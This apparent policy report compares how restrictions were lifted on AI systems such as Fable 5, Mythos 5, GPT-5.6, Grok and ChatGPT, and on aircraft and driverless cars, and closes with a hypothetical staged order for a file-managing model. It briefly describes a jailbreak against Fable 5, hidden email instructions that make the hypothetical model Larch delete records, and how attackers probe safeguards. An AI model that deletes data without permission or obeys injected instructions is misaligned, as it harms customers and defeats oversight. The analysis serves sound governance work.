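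Officials described the problem differently. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the fault or paused access. Another official said that rival models were not national security threats because none exceeded the standard Mythos set. Kessler told Congress that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI, the government's testing centre, handles such assessments.

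Anthropic and the government may have been judging different things. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Officials may have cared more about what else Fable 5 could do if somebody found a broader jailbreak. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed none of the model's special abilities and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The government has not published its own evaluation, so outsiders have detailed evidence from only one side.

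There was also no common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily people can find the technique. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. But it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, so it might score higher on ease. Even with an agreed scale, somebody would have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model.

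### How the order ended

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier to block the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 resists others. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

CAISI tested both the original and the changed safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the order can't have been issued because CAISI's testers thought the original safeguards were weak, although other officials may still have judged the remaining risk too high.

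The models returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote in a letter that appropriate safeguards were in place to let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, and the letter kept the remaining requirements in force "until further notice", according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

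Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense because the government knew who would be using it, so the safeguard was mainly the choice of users. Anybody could sign up for Fable 5, so its safeguard had to be in the product.

On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. In an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said the decision was based on the export control bureau's evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented". Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

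According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Anthropic's own, more specific list includes early government access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and advance copies of its threat reports. The department reserved the right to consider reimposing a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

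That reservation probably made the order easier to lift, because an official who can quickly restore a restriction risks less by ending it. But Anthropic and its customers cannot tell from the phrase "should circumstances change" what might cause the models to be withdrawn again.

It is also impossible to tell which change was decisive. By 30 June, Anthropic had a new classifier, CAISI had more test results, and the government had promises about future models. Another developer in the same position would not know whether fixing the fault would be enough or whether it would also have to make similar promises.

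Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Thomas and colleagues that the decision showed there was now a process for setting standards for US models. Five senators saw much less of a process. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Schiff, they complained that the department and the company had negotiated for eighteen days out of public view. They asked for criteria for lifting restrictions as well as imposing them, and for a way to distinguish between isolated jailbreaks, faults that a company can repair, and capabilities that are too dangerous to release. They also asked how a company could submit technical evidence and how it could appeal.

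The senators gave the administration 30 days to reply. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework for advanced models in early August but declined to publish it. The think tank accepts that the June order may have been legitimate, but wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override for any future order.

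The legal technology company Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The department withdrew the controls a week later.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

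OpenAI agreed. About 20 partners got access at first, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff the government was approving customers one by one, according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June, OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

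CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman says the company made "many changes" after going back and forth with the administration. He does not list them there, so it is hard to judge how much safer they made the model.

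The government and the press disagreed about whether any restriction had been lifted. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed. A White House official replied that no such permission was "required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to companies. Yet a week earlier, Lutnick had said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

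The White House was legally right, since no order barred OpenAI from releasing the model. But the request came less than two weeks after the action against Anthropic, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary route. A company that refused such a request would have had good reason to expect an order.

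The informal arrangement let OpenAI keep GPT-5.6 available to some customers throughout and avoid a sudden withdrawal. But OpenAI had no order to appeal against, and no document explained when the request would end. If talks had stalled in July, OpenAI would have had to choose between waiting longer and testing whether the request was really voluntary.

### Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia

In January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia followed the next day.

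Newswav's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia* reports that, before imposing the restriction, the Malaysian regulator sent notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards against content that might break the country's communications law. X replied that users could report abuse. The regulator considered this inadequate because it did not address the risks in the tool's design. Users can report an image only after someone has made it, when the person in it may already have suffered harm.

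When Malaysia blocked Grok, it said access would remain blocked until effective safeguards were in place, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). The regulator did not define "effective", but X at least knew that it had to prevent sexual deepfakes, not just respond to complaints.

Officials met X's representatives on 21 January, and the regulator lifted the block on 23 January, after 12 days. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator's statement that X had confirmed the required measures. The Sun Malaysia reports that the regulator did not say what the measures were, although it said that the authorities were monitoring X's compliance. The public therefore could not see whether X had met the condition.

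Indonesia allowed Grok back after 22 days, on weaker terms. Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* describes a letter in which X set out several layers of measures against misuse. The ministry's head of digital monitoring called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". Indonesia thus restored access based on a written plan and intended to check the results afterwards.

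This order of events has some logic, because a regulator cannot easily find out how a safeguard works among millions of users while nobody in the country can use the service. But if the safeguard fails, the service's users and the people in their images are harmed. A smaller first stage, such as restoring text while keeping image generation blocked, would have reduced the potential harm.

RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, observes that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines (which announced its own ban on 15 January) all presented their restrictions as conditional and corrective. That made the restrictions easier to end without admitting a mistake, because a regulator that says from the outset that a block will end when the company improves its product can lift the block and claim success.

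### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 under EU privacy law. It objected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, lacked a legal basis for training its models on so much of it, and did not check users' ages. The order barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and the company responded by blocking ChatGPT there.

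On 12 April, the authority published a list of what OpenAI had to do, mostly by the end of the month. The company had to explain its use of data and change the legal basis it claimed for training. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false information about them corrected or erased. It also had to ask users their age, and had until the end of September to introduce a full age-verification system.

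ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block and 16 days after the authority published its list of required changes. OpenAI had to make some of the changes before returning but could make others afterwards. If the authority had required all of them first, ChatGPT might have stayed blocked until the autumn, awaiting an age verification system.

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned, and in December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. An Italian court later annulled the fine. The fine and the block were separate decisions, so the annulment does not by itself show that the block was a mistake. It also came too late to shorten the block.

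The authority's action against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek went differently. It asked the companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they stored it, and they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered them to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. There is no sign that it has lifted the order, and setting conditions for lifting it would be of little use if the companies still reject the authority's jurisdiction.

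### Restrictions that did not end

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Three weeks earlier, a car with a human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The department found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

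The suspension had no end date. The department told Cruise what steps it had to take to apply for reinstatement, and said it would approve an application only once it was satisfied that the company had met the requirements. In the meantime Cruise could test cars with a safety driver on board, so it could still gather evidence for an application.

Cruise never got its driverless permits back. In December 2024, more than 13 months after the suspension, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension surely contributed to those difficulties, but the company might have left the market anyway.

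The department has since drawn up rules that would let it restrict a permit in smaller ways, for example by limiting the number of cars or where they may drive. It could then correct a moderate problem without shutting a company down, and let a suspended fleet return a few streets at a time.

The US Defense Department's removal of Anthropic's products has also lasted, though it affects the government's own use of AI, not the public's. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026, the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department moved to designate the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

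Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. A judge in California blocked one of them and the president's directive 17 days later, then permanently cancelled that designation in August. But a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, so the department could keep removing the products from its systems.

The first ruling shows that a court can sometimes act about as fast as a negotiation. The government withdrew the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days. A judge might have been slower in that case, because it depended on secret evidence about a security risk. The two rulings also show that a company may gain little from winning once if officials have restricted it under more than one law.

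### Comparing the cases

The table counts the days until the public regained or first gained general access, except where it gives another measure.

| Case | Who restricted it, and under what law | Who could lift it | Conditions published in advance | How long it lasted | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority; EU privacy law | The authority | Yes, in a detailed list 12 days after the block | 28 days | New privacy notice, rights to object and age question |
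| Cruise, California, 2023 | Department of Motor Vehicles; state vehicle rules | The department | It gave Cruise the steps for reinstatement | Never lifted | Cruise's owner ended the taxi business |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Data protection authority; EU privacy law | The authority | No list comparable to ChatGPT's | No sign of lifting | The companies denied that EU law applied |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Communications ministry; rules on online content | The ministry | In general terms | 22 days | Written plan from X |
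| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Communications regulator; communications law | The regulator | In general terms: "effective safeguards" | 12 days | X confirmed unspecified measures |
| Anthropic products, US military, 2026 | Defense Department; supply-chain laws | The department or a court | No | One designation blocked 17 days after Anthropic sued; the other upheld | A court ruling |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Commerce Department; export controls | The department or a court | No | 14 days for some users of Mythos 5; 19 for Fable 5 | New classifier, more testing and commitments |
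| GPT-5.6, US, 2026 | White House offices; voluntary request | Formally, OpenAI itself | No | 13 days | More testing and "many changes" |

Five of the eight restrictions ended within four weeks, after 19 days on average. That average is misleading because it leaves out the three that did not fully end. The median for all eight is 25 days, halfway between Indonesia's 22 and Italy's 28. All eight are well-known cases, however, and a regulator that quietly blocked a small company's product for two years would probably not have attracted enough attention to be included.

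Systems with more detailed conditions did not return faster. Italy published the most detailed list, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for longer than any other system that came back. Malaysia stated its condition in a few words and lifted its block after 12 days. But OpenAI had to make broader changes than X apparently did, and ChatGPT returned 16 days after OpenAI learned what they were. If Italy had published its list with the original order, ChatGPT might have returned nearly two weeks sooner.

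Published conditions have a clearer advantage for people outside the talks, who can check a company's changes against them. Anyone could compare ChatGPT's new privacy notice and age question with the Italian list. Outsiders cannot do this for Grok in Malaysia or for Fable 5, because the Malaysian regulator did not name the measures and the US government never said what it required.

How a restriction ends also seems to depend heavily on the company. OpenAI, X and Anthropic wanted their products back and could change them within weeks. DeepSeek rejected the regulator's authority, and Cruise had to regain the trust of a regulator that had accused it of misrepresenting the facts. A software company can replace a classifier much faster than a taxi company can prove its cars are safe. These differences could easily outweigh any effect of the procedure.

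None of this shows that a restriction was excessive, because that depends on the risk as well as how long the restriction lasted. Nineteen days would be far too long to restrict a harmless model, but far too short if the model could still help attackers disable a power grid.

A period without serious accidents after a system returns is also weak evidence that the system is safe. If each of the five restored systems had an independent 10% chance of causing a serious accident soon after its return, the chance that none of them would do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Most of the systems also came back with new safeguards, so their later record provides little evidence about what the original versions would have done.

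The harm done by restrictions is also hard to measure. The five senators argued that sudden restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, and pointed out that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. But the price may have risen for other reasons, and customers who switched for three weeks may have switched back. The benefits of restrictions also differ, because the blocks on Grok interrupted a harm that was already happening to identifiable people, whereas the order against Fable 5 was meant to prevent attacks that might never have come. Whether a restriction was excessive depends mainly on this difference, which averaging the cases would hide.

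Better evidence probably exists for Fable 5, because CAISI tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. If the results show that both versions resisted a wide range of attacks about equally well, the nineteen days achieved little beyond a fix for one jailbreak and some promises. If the original version failed in ways Anthropic has not described, the order would look much more reasonable. The government could publish a summary of the results without revealing how to carry out the attacks.

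## What a procedure for lifting a restriction must contain

In most of the AI cases, officials and companies worked out how to lift the restriction only after it had begun. Aviation regulators have had more practice. When they ground an aircraft, they already have rules for test flights, design approvals and inspections, and the manufacturer knows them. The fullest example is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which lasted 20 months in the United States.

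### How the 737 MAX returned

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered pilots to use a revised emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

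The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), had no end date, but it named the head of the FAA as the person who could end it. The test was whether the ban was still necessary to address a safety emergency. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The order also allowed repair and test flights without passengers, so Boeing could gather evidence during the ban.

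The test for ending the ban was vague, and the details came from the investigation. The FAA (2020) identified seven safety issues and a correction for each. For example, MCAS had relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle at which the wing meets the air. The new software compares the readings from both sensors and switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also lets MCAS act only once each time the angle gets too high, and limits its strength so that pilots can always counter it with the control column alone. Other corrections dealt with pilots' checklists, a cockpit warning that had not worked on every aircraft, and sensor repairs.

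FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. They analysed over 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests and did about 50 hours of their own. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and the EU helped assess the new pilot training. In August 2020 the FAA published the corrections it planned to require. It received about 230 submissions from the public and adjusted two checklists, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020).

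That directive required each existing aircraft to have new flight-control and display software, a revised manual, wiring changes, a sensor test and a trial flight before it could return to service. Airlines also had to train their pilots. Lifting the grounding order on 18 November 2020 therefore did not by itself return any aircraft to service.

The timing also prevented a gap between the old restriction and the new requirements. Under the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the old order stayed in force for existing US aircraft until the directive took effect two days later. The FAA ended the order immediately for newly certified aircraft, but those had to meet the new design. FAA inspectors would also review each one in person, according to the agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

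### Returning the 787 without knowing the cause

On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery failure. The FAA grounded the US fleet the same day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013) barred each US 787 from flying until its operator had modified the battery system, or taken other action, using a method approved by an FAA office in Seattle, which had not yet approved one.

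The FAA approved the aircraft's return to service after 100 days, although investigators still did not know what had caused either battery failure. Its April 2013 directive required three layers of protection. Boeing changed the battery to make cell failure less likely, insulated the cells to make a failure less likely to spread, and put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure that would vent heat and smoke outside the aircraft. The enclosure was meant to protect the aircraft from a battery fire, whatever its cause.

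The FAA ended the groundings of the Boeing 737 MAX and 787 when it accepted evidence of safety, not on a date it had set beforehand. Boeing showed that it had corrected known faults in the 737 MAX, but for the 787 it mainly showed that it had limited the damage an unexplained fault could do. AI developers often cannot explain why a model misbehaves, so they too may need to limit the damage, for example by restricting which files a model can change. This works less well when the danger is information the model gives out, because a developer cannot contain information once a user has it.

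### Who decides and who checks

The FAA both imposed and lifted the 737 MAX grounding. A body that imposed a restriction already knows the case and can end it without anyone else's consent. But it may keep the restriction too long for fear of blame. The FAA's reputation was also at stake because it had approved the original design. A different body would avoid some of these problems but would have to learn the case from the beginning. If both bodies have to agree, either can delay lifting the restriction.

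The FAA made the decision itself but asked a board of outside and internal experts, none of whom had worked on the original approval, to review the corrections. The FAA resolved every issue that the board considered essential for the aircraft's return to service. The EU's regulator, EASA, made a separate decision and published its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) ten weeks after the FAA lifted its order. A second full review protects better against the first regulator's mistakes, but it requires specialists that a new AI regulator may not have.

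The company usually has to produce most of the evidence, since it knows the system and owns the test equipment, but it also wants the system to pass. According to AIN's *Senate Report Blasts FAA and Boeing Over Max Recertification* (2020), a US Senate committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA pilots during simulator tests of how quickly crews react to an MCAS failure. If the committee was right, those tests were not independent even though the regulator's own staff took part.

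A regulator can repeat some of the company's tests to help check its results. When EASA's pilots simulated several failures, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents, although EASA did not find an unsafe condition. An AI regulator could repeat a random sample of the developer's tests and add some that the developer has not seen.

### What the evidence has to cover

A company wants a fixed list of things to correct so that it can plan its return, while a regulator wants to be free to add to the list if it discovers another danger. The 737 MAX review supports the regulator's position, because it uncovered wiring that could have moved the aircraft's tail surfaces without a command from the pilots. The wiring had not caused either crash, so a list based only on the crashes would have left it out.

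But a review that can always expand may never finish. EASA dealt with this by sorting its findings by severity. Boeing had to correct anything unsafe before the aircraft returned, or accept a limit on how airlines used it. For instance, Boeing had not suitably tested how one type of high-precision navigation worked with faulty sensors, so EASA ran its own simulator tests. The results did not fully meet EASA's regulatory objective, so it banned that type of operation. Less serious issues could wait, though some had deadlines. Boeing had 12 months after the return to study how crews respond to cockpit alerts. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule and let a new finding delay a system's return only if it is dangerous enough to have justified a restriction by itself.

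### The evidence problem

A system that is switched off produces no record of safe use. Tests can partly make up for this, but showing that a failure is rare takes many tests.

Suppose a system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. The chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

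(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 tests with no failures, a regulator can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Reaching the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 tests with no failures. If one of the 300 tests fails, the regulator can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 1.6%.

When a failure is expected to be very rare, it can be impossible to collect enough safe hours to confirm the expected rate. Boeing had predicted that a 787 battery cell would vent hot gas about once in 10 million flight hours, according to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. It happened twice in the fleet's first 52,000 hours. If the prediction had been right and the failures were independent, the chance of this would have been about one in 74,000. But to support the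 prediction by counting safe hours, the fleet would have needed 30 million of them, almost 600 times as many hours as it had flown.

Engineers therefore cause failures deliberately and check that the aircraft survives them. These tests must be severe enough and must use the version that will enter service. The NTSB found that the battery's manufacturer had not tested it under the worst conditions possible in service, and that the battery it tested differed from the final design. An AI developer would make the second mistake if it tested a model and then changed the safeguards before release.

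Deliberate attackers cause a further problem, because the 3/*n* rule assumes that later use will resemble the tests. Suppose one request in 100 gets past a model's safeguards. An ordinary user who makes one request has a 1% chance of getting past them by accident. An attacker who tries 300 different requests has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then repeat and share it. From that point the failure rate for attackers is close to 100%, however many clean tests the model passed. Testing 300 slight variations on one attack may also provide little more evidence than a single test. A regulator can learn more about the risk from attackers by measuring how much time and skill a determined team needs to break the safeguards.

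Limited access can provide the missing record of ordinary use. After *n* clean tests, a stage that allows *m* further uses should produce no more than about 3*m*/*n* failures on average, if the upper bound holds. With 300 clean tests and 3,000 uses, that limit is 30 failures. If all 3,000 uses go well, the next stage can allow 30,000 uses with the same limit, and each later stage can again be ten times as large as the one before if no failures occur. Whether 30 failures are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does, so early stages also need safeguards that reduce that harm.

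### Deadlines for a reply

After an emergency order, US aviation law requires the FAA to begin a proceeding immediately and to give it priority where practicable, but the order grounding the 737 MAX set no deadline for the FAA to finish. A deadline would let a company plan and prevent officials from refusing an application by leaving it unanswered. But officials rushing to meet it may reject a good application to be safe, or approve a bad one without studying it.

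The effect of a deadline depends on when it starts to run. Boeing submitted its final design documents for the 737 MAX on 16 October 2020, and the FAA approved the design 32 days later. A 60-day deadline running from the complete application would not have shortened the grounding. If it had run from the day of the grounding order, the FAA would have had to decide before the evidence existed.

The procedure also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. The restriction can lapse, it can stay in force, or the decision can pass to another body that has been following the case and can decide quickly.

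### What an appeal can achieve

In April 2010 an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. The US Interior Department then ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which owns ships that support such drilling, sued. According to Courthouse News, the department had claimed that seven engineering experts had reviewed its policy, but five of them had never recommended the halt. In June a federal judge, Martin Feldman, blocked the halt because the department had not adequately explained or justified it.

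Within weeks, the department issued a second moratorium with a fuller explanation. Feldman found that it was substantially the same as the first and would do the industry the same financial harm, according to JURIST's *Federal judge finds US government in contempt for drilling moratorium* (2011). He held the department in contempt and awarded Hornbeck $530,000 in fees and costs. The Fifth Circuit overturned the contempt finding in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013). It accepted that the department had acted to avoid the effect of Feldman's injunction, but held that the department had not violated the injunction because it did not clearly require the department to let drilling resume.

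A court could thus strike down a badly justified restriction, but that did not stop the agency from imposing another with better reasons. The court also did not decide whether drilling was safe. The department lifted the second moratorium in October 2010, but companies still bore the cost of idle equipment because it did not approve the first new permit for the affected type of well until the end of February 2011. The dispute over contempt continued until December 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it (SCOTUSblog's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell*).

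It would be dangerous to bar an agency from ever reissuing a restriction, since its first order may have been right about the risk but badly written. A reasonable compromise is to let the agency act again only if it has new evidence or answers the court's objection, and to require the court to state whether the system may operate in the meantime. A technical panel could hear disputes about test results, since it would probably be faster than a court and better able to judge them.

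### Staged return and the power to restrict again

An AI system can often return in steps, whereas a bank regulator can usefully cut a capital buffer all at once. A staged return limits the harm if the decision to lift the restriction is wrong. But somebody has to choose the first users, and may favour some companies over others. Early users may also be unusually careful, in which case their good record is weak evidence of how the public will use the system. And a temporary stage may last too long if nobody has set the conditions for ending it. Perez describes the return of Fable 5 as a structured reopening of a kind that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect.

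A regulator can sometimes restrict a product without taking it out of use. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. People kept driving the cars, which received a software update with extra warnings and controls. This kind of restriction disrupts users much less than a ban and allows evidence to be gathered from continued use, but it leaves users exposed if the correction fails. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, after further crashes involving cars that had received it. The FAA's order after the Lion Air crash also left people exposed to this risk, because the 737 MAX kept flying until the second crash.

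As with Fable 5, a restriction is easier to lift if the regulator can restore it, but the company is then unsure what might lead the regulator to do so. The procedure should therefore specify which events allow a new restriction and how far the regulator can go in response to each. For example, the regulator might return the system to an earlier stage after a minor fault and fully suspend it only after something worse.

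### A worked order

Suppose an AI model called Larch manages files and email for businesses. It has deleted some customers' records without permission, in a few cases because an attacker had hidden instructions in an email. On 1 March 2027 a regulator orders the developer to suspend it. The order describes the fault and lets the developer keep testing Larch on copied data. It also sets up a panel of three experts who had no part in the decision to suspend Larch. The developer can appeal to the panel about the evidence and to a court about the law.

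| Step | Who may use Larch | Evidence needed | If the regulator does not reply within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 20 companies, with an employee approving every deletion | 300 clean tests, and ten days of attempted attacks without success | The panel has seven days to decide; if it does not, stage 1 begins |
| Stage 2 | All customers, with compulsory backups | 3,000 clean tasks in stage 1, and another ten days of attempted attacks without success | The panel has seven days to decide; if it does not, stage 1 continues |
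| End of the order | All customers, without special conditions | 90 days in stage 2 without an unauthorised deletion | The order ends |

On 22 March the developer submits a repaired version. A laboratory chosen by the regulator tests it on 300 tasks that the developer has not seen, drawn at random from customers' past work. Larch makes two unauthorised deletions. The observed failure rate is 0.7%, but the upper bound is about 2.1%, above the 1% maximum that the order is meant to ensure. On 2 April the regulator refuses the application and gives the developer the records of both failures.

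The developer may not resubmit the same version. A model that fails 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing any one round of 300 tasks, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten rounds. The order therefore requires the developer to explain what it has changed, and the laboratory uses 300 new tasks each time.

A second version passes, and a team of outside security experts fails to break it in ten days. The developer submits the complete results on 26 April, so the regulator must reply by 10 May. It misses the deadline, and the case goes to the panel, which approves stage 1 on 14 May. If the panel had also failed to decide by 17 May, stage 1 would have begun anyway. That default is acceptable because an employee checks every deletion in stage 1, so a mistaken return would probably do little harm. In stage 2 Larch deletes files without asking, so if the deadline for approving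 stage 2 is missed, Larch stays in stage 1.

By 30 June the 20 companies have given Larch 3,000 tasks, and it has proposed no unauthorised deletions. The upper bound on its failure rate is now about 0.1%, though this is somewhat optimistic because tasks from the same company tend to be alike. The second round of attacks also fails. The regulator replies on time, and stage 2 begins on 12 July.

On 9 August a customer reports that a new kind of hidden instruction has made Larch delete 40 files, all of which the backups restore. Under the order, the regulator can return Larch to stage 1 the same day, and must publish its reasons within three days. The regulator could suspend Larch completely only if the backups had failed too. The developer blocks the technique, the outside team spends ten days trying variations on it, and Larch returns to stage 2 on 30 August. The 90 days start again, so the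 order will end on 28 November if Larch makes no further unauthorised deletions.
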